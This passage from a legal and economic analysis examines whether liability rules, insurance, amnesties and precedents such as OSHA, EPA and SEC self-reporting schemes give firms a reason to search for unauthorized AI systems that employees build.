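The firm does not look. Most of the $432,000 is compensation for harm that has already happened, which the audit turns from a remote risk into a likely bill. If q is the chance that a hidden system comes to light without an audit, the firm looks only if

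q × $600,000 > $20,000 + $400,000 + 0.2 × q × $600,000,

which means that q must exceed 87.5%. If discovery were certain, the firm would save exactly the $80,000 of harm that the audit prevents, so its interests and the public's would coincide.

The firm's third option is to look, shut the system down and tell nobody. If the audit does not make exposure more likely, this costs $20,000 + 0.8 × 0.1 × $500,000 + $12,000 = $72,000, far less than coming forward but still more than not looking. Silence can also break the law, for instance when the GDPR requires the firm to report a data breach. Arlen and Kraakman add that investigators can obtain a firm's records and that its employees may report it, so the audit file may raise the chance of exposure above 10%.

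Lawmakers could change the firm's choice by reducing the damages it owes when it finds the system on its own. If they changed nothing else, they would have to cut damages to 7% of the harm, from $500,000 to $35,000. The firm would then also prefer coming forward to staying silent, which has an expected cost of $50,000.

A penalty for not auditing, payable only if the system comes to light, would have to reach $3.72 million, because the firm has only a 10% chance of paying it. Even then, the firm could audit, find the system and keep quiet. To prevent that, the law would also need a concealment penalty of at least $4.5 million.

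### Which assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows what would make looking as cheap for the firm as not looking.

| Assumption | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking | Needed chance that the system comes to light | Or damages after self-discovery cut to | Or penalty for not auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $60,000 | $432,000 | 87.5% | 7% | $3.72 million |
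| The audit is free | $60,000 | $412,000 | 83% | 12% | $3.52 million |
| The audit finds the system 38% of the time | $60,000 | $247,200 | 92% | 1.5% | $1.87 million |
| Half of hidden systems come to light anyway | $300,000 | $480,000 | 87.5% | 55% | $360,000 |
| Future harm is $1 million | $150,000 | $450,000 | 35% | 25% | $3 million |
| No harm has happened yet | $10,000 | $22,000 | 25% | No cut is enough | $120,000 |

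Making the audit free hardly changes anything, so subsidies for detection software would not solve the problem. Raising the chance of outside discovery has a much larger effect. If outsiders would discover half of hidden systems, the penalty needed to make the firm search falls by about 90%. Searching is therefore more worthwhile for the firm when customers can find out that software decided their claim and when regulators inspect.

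In the last row, the system has not yet caused harm, so an audit uncovers no liability for past harm and a penalty of $120,000 is enough to make the firm audit. A firm that audits every year from the start is in this position each time, but a firm that has put off its first audit for five years has more to lose by starting. A rule that forgives past harm once, when the firm begins to audit, would remove that obstacle without permanently lowering damages.

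Canale and Soulis's detector found an intermittent agent in 38% of single scans. A weaker audit costs the firm less because it uncovers fewer liabilities, but it prevents less than half as much harm.

The example also assumes that the firm knows it has a hidden system, while a real firm would only suspect one. If the chance that one exists is 50%, the $20,000 audit has nothing to find half the time, and the penalty needed rises to $3.92 million.

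### The rules compared

The next table applies each rule to the original example. The discount and the penalty are slightly stronger than the minimum, so the firm has a clear reason to look. The last column shows how much victims can expect to receive and how much harm they can expect to suffer.

| Rule | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking | Does the firm look? | Victims receive, out of total harm |
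|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $60,000 | $432,000 | No | $60,000 of $600,000 |
| Negligence, covering only harm the audit would have prevented | $10,000 | $20,000 | No | $10,000 of $600,000 |
| Damages cut to 5% after self-discovery | $60,000 | $52,000 | Yes | $32,000 of $520,000 |
| $4 million penalty for not auditing | $460,000 | $432,000 | Yes | $412,000 of $520,000 |
| Complete due-diligence defense | $60,000 | $20,000 | Yes | Nothing of $520,000 |
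| Arlen and Kraakman's mixed rule | $600,000 | $540,000 | Yes | $412,000 of $520,000, plus $108,000 in penalties |

Vicarious liability in England, France and the Netherlands resembles the first row when the employee was careless and acting for the employer. The negligence row assumes that the employee was careful, so the firm is liable only for its own failure to audit. A court applying the Hand formula would find that failure unreasonable, because a $20,000 audit would have prevented $80,000 of harm. The firm still does not look, because it would owe only the $100,000 of later harm and would have to pay it one time in ten. Its expected liability is therefore $10,000, which is less than the cost of the audit.

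A complete defense leads the firm to look because it removes liability for past harm. Britain's Equality Act and section 831 of the German Civil Code both take this approach, although a court may demand more than one audit. People the system has already harmed lose an expected $50,000 in compensation. People it would otherwise harm later gain $70,000, because most of them never suffer the harm. Together, the two groups are $20,000 better off than under full liability, where the firm does not look, but this gain does not help the policyholder whose ceiling has already collapsed.

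Firms also respond to the defense only when they think a hidden system is likely enough. If the chance that one exists is below a third, not looking costs less than $20,000 even without the defense, so the firm doesn't look. But the public would benefit from the audit whenever the chance is above a quarter.

Arlen and Kraakman favor a mixed rule under which the firm always pays, but pays much more if it did not police itself. In the example, their formula makes a firm that did not look pay ten times the harm, because hidden systems are discovered one time in ten. A firm that looked pays about 1.26 times the harm, to make up for the systems its audit misses. Looking then saves the firm $60,000, which equals the public's net gain from the audit.

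The mixed rule must also give the firm a reason to report the system after finding it. Reporting costs the firm about $631,000, while staying silent carries a 10% chance of a higher sanction, so that sanction must be at least $6.31 million. Arlen and Kraakman also prefer separate credit for monitoring and for reporting in many cases. If a firm gets credit only for doing both, and it fears that its staff will not report what they find, it may stop monitoring as well.

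The main objection to this rule is that courts would have to estimate how likely a hidden system was to be discovered, after it had been discovered. Arlen and Kraakman accept that this is difficult but argue that the higher sanction need not be exact, as long as it is high enough and courts can recognize good policing. If courts make mistakes about policing, a very high sanction leads firms to police too much. For unauthorized AI, that would mean intrusive monitoring of staff, which European data protection law restricts.

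### Audits that are not meant to find anything

Any rule that rewards a firm for auditing also rewards it for appearing to audit. Suppose a firm can buy a certificate for $2,000 from a consultant who checks nothing. Under the complete defense, the certificate saves the firm $18,000 if the court accepts it. If courts rejected such certificates at least 30% of the time, a real audit would be cheaper.

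The firm has a much stronger incentive to fake an audit under the $4 million penalty, because a fake audit avoids the payment for past harm that a real one would trigger. The fake costs the firm $62,000 in total, compared with $432,000 for a real audit. Unless the penalty were higher, courts would have to recognize the fake more than 92% of the time to make the real audit cheaper.

The discount for self-discovery avoids this problem because a firm receives it only if it finds an unauthorized system. But a firm that searched honestly and missed the system gets no discount. Arlen and Kraakman warn that rewarding results this way may not produce the right amount of monitoring.

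A weak audit is harder to recognize than a fake one. In the example, an audit that finds the system 38% of the time costs the firm $184,800 less than one that finds it 80% of the time. A court that asks only whether the firm scanned its computers will therefore encourage weak scans. It also needs to ask when the scans ran, which computers they covered and what happened to the alerts. Arlen and Kraakman observe that courts can check installed equipment, such as tape recorders, more easily than human effort. By that reasoning, scan logs and automatic limits on logins are better evidence than a statement that managers were watching.

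Written policies can also serve mainly to shift blame to the employee who broke them. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, uses this kind of shifting to explain how corporate criminal law evolved, with companies and their agents passing the risk of liability and loss to each other.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm with only $300,000 cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss from not looking is at most $30,000, however large the penalty. The $4 million penalty that persuades a rich firm to audit would not persuade this one. In the example, a penalty for not auditing can work only on a firm with at least $4.32 million. The complete defense still works on any firm with more than $200,000, because it relieves the firm of liability instead of adding to its losses.

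This problem is not rare. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study of organizations that US federal courts convicted between 1984 and 1990, which found that 35.7% had too little money to pay for the harm they had done. Small firms may also have the least capacity to manage AI.

One remedy is to inspect firms for audits without waiting for harm to come to light. If inspectors visited half of all firms, a $744,000 penalty for not auditing would be enough in the original example, instead of $3.72 million. But inspections are expensive, and a firm with $300,000 still could not pay the penalty.

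### Insurance and AI exclusions

Liability insurance reduces the firm's reluctance to look. If its policy covers all the damages in the example, looking costs the firm only the $20,000 audit and not looking costs nothing. A premium discount of more than $20,000 for doing the audit would then make looking cheaper.

The insurer has little reason to offer one. Like the firm, it benefits when harm goes undiscovered, because it expects to pay $412,000 if the firm looks and $60,000 if the firm does not. Even if the policy covers only future harm, the audit reduces the insurer's expected payments by just $8,000, from $10,000 to $2,000, which is less than the audit costs.

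Some firms may have no cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add to general liability policies standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes harm arising from generative AI. A firm with such an exclusion faces the original choice between $60,000 and $432,000, and if the firm is poor, victims lose what may be their best source of payment.

The effect of an insurance exclusion depends on its wording. One that excludes only AI systems known to management would discourage firms from looking for unauthorized ones. A firm that found an agent on Monday and needed until Friday to replace it would lose cover for that agent during the week, while a firm that never looked would stay insured.

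An exclusion for firms that keep no inventory of their AI systems would have the opposite effect. The firm would spend $20,000 on the audit to keep its cover, and the insurer would compensate victims. But if one firm in 20 had a hidden system like the one in the example, the insurer would have to charge each firm about $20,600, while a firm that bought no insurance and did not look would expect to lose only $3,000. Firms that fear a ruinous claim might still buy the policy, but many would not unless the law or a large customer required it.

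### What a ban changes

Companies often respond to unauthorized AI with a ban. The model that Canale and Soulis cite for the claim that bans barely reduce risk is by Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*. It ranks organizations on five levels, from prohibition to "optimized" governance. Its main measure is the gap between the protection that AI risk frameworks offer on paper and the part an organization can enforce when staff use personal accounts:

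gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × C)

C is the share of seven types of technical control that the organization has in place, such as software that stops confidential data from leaving the network. The 0.77 depends on an assumption that only a quarter of the frameworks' protection remains when the account belongs to the employee. At the prohibition level, the organization has a written ban and no controls, so C is 0 and the gap is 0.77. With all seven types in place, the gap falls to 0.08.

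The model cannot test whether bans work, because it assumes that a ban has no technical effect and uses that level as its baseline. Its finding that prohibition leaves risk near the baseline follows from this assumption. Varying the assumption about personal accounts changes the gap at the prohibition level to between 0.63 and 0.86, but a ban still has no effect in the model. Bello and Hastings call the model directional, not empirical. The finding also doesn't apply to a ban that the company enforces by blocking websites, which belongs to a higher level.

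Bello and Hastings's better argument is that a ban without a usable alternative leads employees to hide AI use that had been visible. Samsung's ban on generative AI tools, for example, did not remove its engineers' reason for using them. The paper's equations do not include concealment, but surveys in which most employees admit hiding their AI use make the argument plausible.

Concealment can make a ban look more effective than it is. Suppose ten employees have each built a system like the one in the example. The firm bans these systems and threatens dismissal, and two of the employees stop. The other eight hide their systems more carefully, so the chance that each system is discovered falls from 10% to 5%. Total harm falls by 20%, from $6 million to $4.8 million. The firm's expected liability falls by 60%, from $600,000 to $240,000, and two-thirds of that saving comes from better hiding.

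Suppose the firm instead offers an approved tool, and five of the ten employees switch to it while the other five remain as easy to find as before. Harm falls by half, to $3 million, and the firm's expected liability falls to $300,000. The approved tool prevents two and a half times as much harm as the ban, but under full liability the ban saves the firm $60,000 more.

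## Rules that reward organizations for looking

Regulators in several fields have dealt with firms that save money by not looking for their own violations. Some regulators reduce or waive the penalty if an organization can show that it looked. The older schemes predate workplace AI, but several cover employees who break a known rule out of their employer's sight, which is also how many unauthorized AI systems arise.

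### Workplace safety

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues citations to employers, even when a worker caused the violation by ignoring instructions. The employer can have the citation dismissed if it proves that the misconduct was unpreventable. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* sets out what most jurisdictions require it to show:

- that it had a rule which, if followed, would have prevented the violation
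- that it had made sure its workers knew the rule
- that it had ways of finding out when they broke it
- that it took action against those it caught

Under the manual, for example, an inspector who sees a saw running without its guard should find out how long it has run that way, whether supervisors were nearby and whether the employer monitored compliance, none of which a safety handbook shows.

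A shipyard in Mobile, Alabama, lost the defense because it had no record of enforcing its rules. In June 2016 a supervisor and a colleague worked in a barge's tank without fall protection, and the supervisor fell eight or nine feet. A judge accepted the shipyard's explanation that it had no earlier disciplinary records because there had been no earlier violations. OSHRC, the independent commission that hears employers' appeals, reversed the judge in 2020. The shipyard had produced no written evidence of discipline for any safety violation before the accident. It also promoted the colleague less than three weeks after the fall, and eight months later it had still not disciplined the supervisor.

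An insurer that bans unapproved AI but has never caught anyone using it would have trouble making the same argument. In a large survey, more than four in ten employees admitted breaking their employer's AI rules, so a spotless record suggests that nobody checked. The law firm Schwabe advises employers that an inspector may find audits more credible if they uncovered and corrected some violations than if they uncovered none. The defense therefore gives employers a reason to look for violations, which a defense based on written policies does not.

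Employers do not have to catch everything. In *New River Electrical Corp. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2022), a live wire severely burned a worker, and the company fired two supervisors who had tried to conceal the safety breaches behind the accident. A federal appeals court reversed a ruling that had denied the company the defense.

The public loses little by allowing the defense, since an employer that fails to prove it pays the penalty. But nobody appears to have measured whether the defense makes employers inspect more. The penalty at the shipyard was $4,900, which gives an employer little reason to run an inspection program. Employers have other reasons to prevent accidents, including the cost of insuring injured workers, and an accident that puts someone in the hospital is hard to hide. When a hidden AI agent refuses a valid insurance claim, the mistake is much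 easier to miss.

### Environmental audits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 to persuade companies to find and report their own violations. One part of an environmental penalty removes the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, the "gravity" part, reflects how serious the violation was. According to EPA (2021), a company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays no gravity penalty.

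The company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, disclose it within 21 days, correct it within 60 days and prevent it from recurring. It must come forward before the government or a private plaintiff prompts it to. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. According to FedCenter, a federal information service, the reduction is 75% if the company found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions.

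Suppose a company saved $30,000 by skipping a required test and faces a gravity penalty of $70,000. Reporting the violation after a systematic audit reduces its payment from $100,000 to $30,000, while reporting it after a chance discovery reduces the payment to $47,500. Having an audit program therefore saves the company $17,500. The policy also offers protection from a recommendation for criminal prosecution, and EPA promises not to routinely request audit reports, because companies feared that inspectors would use them to find targets.

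Nearly 28,000 facilities used the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to an EPA figure quoted in EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. In that period, the EPA refused fewer than a dozen penalty reductions because of serious harm or imminent danger. That count may make the policy look more generous than it is, because companies with serious violations may not have applied.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the policy with violations the EPA found by its usual methods in 1994–1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17% of the others. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify authorities about batteries at 229 sites. The EPA also initially proposed lower penalties in the self-reported cases, which suggests that those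 violations were less serious. Companies seem to have disclosed paperwork errors and either kept quiet about pollution or fixed it without telling anyone.

There is better evidence that companies behave well after they disclose. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile reduced their scrutiny of such facilities. An earlier version of the paper found the improvement only among facilities with clean past records. The policy may therefore help an agency decide whom to inspect less, but do little to change companies with bad records. Researchers disagree about whether inspections prompt companies to disclose. Some find no link, while others find that companies disclose mostly when they fear the agency will catch them.

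The Audit Policy reduces the penalties a company owes the government, but not the damages it owes its neighbors. Under a similar policy for unauthorized AI, the insurer would have little reason to report the claims handler's agent, because doing so would invite claims from every customer the agent had refused. The policy could easily produce a long list of employees who had used a chatbot to correct their grammar.

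### Messages on unapproved apps

The closest precedent for unauthorized AI comes from finance. American securities firms must keep copies of their staff's business communications, but many employees discussed business by text message or WhatsApp on personal phones, and their firms had no copies. Employees did this for convenience, usually against company policy. From December 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged one group of firms after another with failing to keep the records, and often with failing to supervise the staff.

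| Period | Firms fined | Total penalties | Firms that reported themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2024 | Nearly 60 | $1.7 billion | One paid $2.5 million, the lowest penalty |
| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million | Three paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million |
| September 2024 | 11 | $88 million | Two more firms paid nothing |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63 million | One paid a reduced penalty |

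The figures total about $2.2 billion. They come from Jones Day's *SEC Reaffirms Importance of Self-Reporting and Cooperation, but Benefits Remain Ambiguous* (2024), the law firm Seward & Kissel, Compliance Week's *Regs levy $120M in fines over off-channel comms* and A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*.

In 2024, an SEC enforcement official called self-reporting the most significant factor in setting penalties, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. Other factors included cooperation, firm size, how many people had used unapproved apps, and the firm's efforts to comply. In the August 2024 group, the three firms that reported themselves paid an average of $3.9 million, compared with $16.6 million for the other 23. Differences in firm size could explain much of that gap.

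Until September 2024, the reward for coming forward was also incomplete. *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that firms that came forward still paid significant penalties, admitted the same violations as other firms and had to hire compliance consultants. Atom Investors and Qatalyst Partners were the first to avoid a penalty altogether. Seward & Kissel (2024) reports that an adviser that paid nothing had also corrected the problem promptly and given the SEC substantial help in investigating a different entity, which few firms can offer.

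Only three of the 26 firms had reported themselves by August 2024, even though the SEC had been openly investigating for nearly three years. A firm that suspected widespread texting could reasonably think that the SEC might not reach it, and that searching its employees' phones would leave it with violations to admit. The SEC's campaign probably led firms to tighten their rules and buy software that archives text messages. But the extent of the change is uncertain, because an employer can't count the messages on a phone it doesn't control.

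Enforcement then changed with the administration. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had criticized the campaign in 2024, and Uyeda became acting chair in January 2025. The SEC appears not to have brought a comparable group of messaging cases since the one it announced that month. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports that the SEC's enforcement actions of all kinds fell by nearly 22% in the 2025 fiscal year, to 456. Firms must still keep the messages, but one that spent heavily on finding them may now wonder whether it needed to, because a reward for looking loses most of its value without the threat of enforcement.

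### Corporate crime

The US Justice Department makes the most explicit offer. Since March 2026, a single policy has covered all corporate crime except antitrust offenses. According to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem in good time, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A company that cooperates and corrects the problem but doesn't meet all of these conditions can get an agreement not to prosecute, with a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the sentencing range.

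*The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces the policy from a 2016 pilot program on foreign bribery. Companies had complained that they could not predict what they would get for coming forward, so the Department gradually moved from offering possible leniency to presuming it, and in 2025 to committing to it. Companies still cannot be sure how soon they must report. A Department official said in 2023 that most companies reporting within about six months had been in time, but in one case prosecutors found a delay of about nine months too long. A separate rule gives a company 120 days to report a matter after receiving an employee's internal complaint about it.

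Many companies still have good reason to stay silent. Suppose the sentencing range starts at $10 million and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that prosecutors will find out. The expected fine for staying silent is then $1 million. A company that reports but narrowly misses a condition will certainly pay between $2.5 million and $5 million. Even a company that avoids prosecution pays for lawyers, a government investigation and perhaps private lawsuits. Andrews and colleagues, who advise companies, say that some choose not to disclose because the Department may never discover the misconduct and will still reward cooperation if it does. The Department publishes the cases it declines to prosecute, but nobody can count the companies that kept quiet, so the published cases do not show how well the policy works.

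The policy will rarely help with unauthorized AI, because carelessness with an AI tool is seldom a crime. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company had no earlier duty to make it. A company that must notify regulators of a data breach may therefore get no credit for doing so.

The Department's guidance on compliance programs may matter more. Prosecutors use *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* when deciding whether to charge a company and how much to fine it. Since September 2024 it has told them to ask how a company manages the risks of AI in its business, whether it has controls to limit AI to its intended uses, how it monitors and enforces accountability for AI, and how it guards against misuse by insiders. A company that has never looked for unapproved tools has no good answer to the last question. However, the guidance gives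 no fixed discount, and it matters only once prosecutors are investigating.

In the United Kingdom, since September 1, 2025, a large organization commits a crime if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. Prosecutors need not show that management knew about the fraud. The organization has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. Government guidance lists six principles for such procedures, including risk assessment, training, and monitoring and review.

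This offense covers a sales employee who secretly sets up an AI agent to tell customers things the employee knows to be false. It does not cover the claims handler who wanted to clear a backlog, because fraud requires dishonesty. The offense is too new for anyone to know whether it makes companies look harder. A case under the older British offense of failing to prevent bribery shows that self-reporting may not prevent prosecution. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, investigated payments by its own managing director, reported them to the authorities and handed over its documents. Prosecutors charged it anyway, and in 2018 a jury rejected its argument that its procedures had been adequate.

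### AI laws and breach notices

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, rewards companies that look for their own violations. It bans certain uses of AI, such as developing or deploying it with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defense if it discovered the violation through feedback, through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, or by following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the federal standards agency, NIST.

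A company can only test a system it knows about, but a search that uncovers a hidden agent might qualify as an internal review, so the defense could cover unauthorized systems. It adds little protection, because the Texas Act requires intent for most violations, and an unequal effect on different groups does not prove intent by itself. The résumé agent that preferred younger people probably did not violate the Act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation, so a company that never looked can wait for the attorney general's letter and correct the problem then. The defense also does not apply to claims under other laws, such as the federal ban on age discrimination.

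Colorado has moved away from requiring companies to check their AI systems for problems. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to assess high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have given a defense to companies that found and cured violations through testing or internal review while following a recognized risk framework. The state repealed the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it drops the required impact assessments.

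Colorado's new law regulates automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It emphasizes transparency, documentation and consumers' rights, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Telling consumers that software influenced a decision could still lead to the discovery of unauthorized systems. If a company tells customers that it uses no such tools, a customer who receives an odd refusal letter has reason to complain. However, an employee who hides a tool from the company will not notify consumers that it was used.

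Breach-notification laws impose duties on organizations that discover a breach but offer them little in return. According to WSGR Data Advisor, most American states give an organization between 30 and 90 days from discovering or confirming a breach to tell the people affected. Publicly traded companies must also decide, without unreasonable delay after discovering an incident, whether it is material and so must be reported to the SEC. If Community Bank had never noticed its employee's upload, it would have had nothing to file and, so far as is publicly known, law firms would have had no announcement to respond to.

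A few states reward preparation. Ohio, for example, gives a business a defense to tort claims over a data breach if it had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. Unlike the EPA's policy, this defense reduces what the people harmed can recover. It also depends on the program as a whole, so a business might qualify without ever searching for unauthorized AI.

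### Should the results of a search stay secret?

A firm may hesitate to search for unauthorized AI systems because the results could become evidence against it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects communications between a company's staff and its lawyers if their purpose is legal advice, but *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) made clear that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The insurer can withhold its lawyer's opinion of the claims handler's agent, but not the refusal letters or the logs.

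Hiring a consultant through a lawyer does not necessarily protect the consultant's report from disclosure in a lawsuit. After a 2019 breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to give customers' lawyers a report by the security company Mandiant. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and had shared the report widely, so the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned it for business reasons anyway. A routine scan for unapproved AI is even more clearly an ordinary business activity.

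Some American states went further for environmental audits. By August 2001, 25 states had passed laws that kept certain audit documents out of court, and most also gave companies some immunity from penalties, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico's list. Companies had demanded protection after several reported emissions they had previously thought harmless and received large fines. The EPA called the state laws seriously overbroad and threatened to take back enforcement powers from states that adopted them.

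Supporters of an audit privilege argue that staff write frankly only if the firm's legal opponents cannot read the audit, and that victims lose nothing because there would be no audit without the privilege. Critics reply that some firms would audit anyway, and that the privilege would let these firms hide what they found. The legal scholar David Dana, whom Pfaff and Sanchirico cite, argued that privileges would weaken firms' incentives to prevent and correct violations. The objection is especially strong for hidden AI systems, because the audit may be the only document that connects a refusal letter to a piece of software. A refused policyholder who cannot see the audit may never know what to sue over.

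American healthcare has a narrower protection. Under a 2005 federal law, the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organizations stay confidential, but the protection does not cover the patient's own record. Lawmakers could treat AI audits the same way, keeping the staff's discussion of what went wrong confidential while leaving the inventory of systems, the agent's instructions and its logs available to claimants.

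Keeping an audit privileged also conflicts with using it as a defense, because the employer has to show a court how it conducted the audit and what it did with the results. If the only account of the audit is in a confidential memo to a lawyer, the employer must either disclose the memo or give up the defense. OSHA's approach avoids this problem because ordinary inspection and disciplinary records are enough to prove the defense.

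### Amnesties for staff who declare their tools

An organization can find many unauthorized systems by asking the people who built them, but employees will answer honestly only if they expect to lose no more by disclosing a system than by hiding it. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 5% chance of being caught and expects dismissal to cost $40,000, so the expected cost of staying silent is $2,000. If declaring the tool means losing it, and the tool saves the employee $3,000 worth of unpaid overtime a year, the employee will stay silent even if the company promises not to punish anyone. The promise works much better if the company also supplies an approved replacement.

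Aviation has had an amnesty of this kind since the 1970s. Pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which removes details that would identify the reporter. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who report within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. The industry has learned from these reports about near misses that inspectors would not have seen.

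Limiting an amnesty to inadvertent violations would exclude many people who built AI systems, since anyone who knows about a ban breaks it deliberately. An employer's amnesty therefore has to cover deliberate use of a tool, but not use intended for harm or personal gain. Employees who followed the rules and worked longer hours as a result may resent the amnesty. A short amnesty, announced once with a fixed end date, gives employees less reason to break the rules in the hope of another.

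An employer can waive discipline and its own claims against an employee who declares a system, but it cannot stop a customer from suing or a regulator from fining anyone. A declaration also gives managers actual knowledge of the system. If the claims handler declares the agent on Monday and it is still refusing claims in June, the insurer can no longer plead ignorance for anything the agent did after Monday. A company with several hundred declarations should first examine the systems that open customer records, send messages or publish pages, because those can do the most harm while they await review.

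The employer must also reconcile an amnesty with its duty to enforce its rules. The Alabama shipyard lost partly because it had no written record of disciplining anyone for a safety violation before the accident, and the Justice Department's early guidance on self-disclosure treated appropriate discipline as part of correcting a problem. An insurer that forgives everyone might look as lax as the shipyard. It can reduce that risk by recording each declaration, which systems it switched off and why, and by disciplining employees who keep a hidden system after the amnesty ends. An American court might still treat the amnesty as proof that the insurer knew its ban had failed.

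### Whistleblowers

Colleagues who notice a hidden system can also report it outside the company, which makes discovery more likely. In the worked audit example, a higher chance of discovery did far more than cheaper audits to make searching worthwhile. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and in August 2024 the Justice Department began a pilot whistleblower program for certain crimes that other programs did not cover.

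Companies worry that rewards lead employees to go straight to the government before the company can correct the problem. The Department's 120-day rule partly addresses this concern. A company that receives an internal complaint can still earn the full benefit of self-disclosure, even if the employee also goes to the Department, as long as it reports in time and meets the other conditions. A company that ignores a complaint risks losing that benefit, so it has a reason to read the complaints it receives.

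Protection from retaliation is uneven. In the United States, it usually depends on which law the employer has broken, and using an unapproved chatbot may break none. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protections cover only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager must rely on other laws. The European Union requires employers with at least 50 workers to provide an internal reporting channel, and it protects people who report breaches of EU law, including data protection law. The EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report violations of the Act.

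These rules do little to protect the person who built the system. A claims handler who reports a colleague's agent is a whistleblower, but one who reports their own agent needs an amnesty. An employer that offers amnesty in exchange for silence may break the law, because the SEC prohibits agreements that impede people from reporting possible securities violations to it.

### What would work for unauthorized AI

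The requirement to prove a working search, as in workplace safety, transfers most easily to unauthorized AI. An organization has the login records, can count the files an account opens, and can record what it finds and corrects. A judge can review those records without knowing how many systems remain hidden. Washington State already words its workplace safety defense as a test of conduct. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *DOSH Directive 5.10* quotes a statute that requires "steps to discover and correct violations" and enforcement "in practice and not just in theory". Applied to unauthorized AI, the test would deny the defense to an insurer that had an excellent policy but didn't read its logs.

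Discounts for self-reporting transfer less well, because they depend on someone else being able to find the violation.

| Scheme | How outsiders can find a violation | Equivalent for unauthorized AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | Inspections, injured workers and required accident reports | An injured customer, who may not know that software was involved |
| Environment | Inspections, measurements of pollution and neighbors' complaints | No routine inspection, except of some regulated firms |
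| Staff messaging | The SEC can demand records, and the other person in a conversation has a copy | The AI provider may have a copy, but often under the employee's private account |
| Corporate crime | Investigators, informants and paid whistleblowers | Colleagues, if the law protects them |

The older schemes rely on a chance that the authorities will learn of a problem anyway, and banks and hospitals come closest to meeting that condition. Bank examiners can ask for an inventory of AI tools during an ordinary visit, and hospitals must report many breaches of patients' records. Reducing the penalty for problems the organization found and reported would make sense there. But if a manager at a logistics company screens job applicants with a private AI account, no inspector is due and no record reaches the authorities. The company has almost no reason to look, because it does not expect to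 pay the penalty that would be reduced.

A legislature could require organizations to log automated access to customer records and give people who receive an important decision the right to ask how the organization made it. Both measures would make an unauthorized system easier for an outsider to notice, but neither would reveal an employee who pastes files into a chatbot on a personal phone. Offering an approved tool and an amnesty will probably bring more of this use to light than any penalty would, because only the employee knows about it.

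Lawmakers would also have to choose which liability to reduce. The environmental and securities schemes reduce what the organization owes the state, so victims can still claim their full losses. Most harm from unauthorized AI leads to compensation claims, and outside data protection there is often no penalty to reduce. Copying the EPA's policy would therefore do little unless the law first created a penalty for failing to look. Ohio's approach avoids this problem by weakening victims' claims, which leaves the neighbor whose medical details appeared on the claims handler's page to bear the loss.
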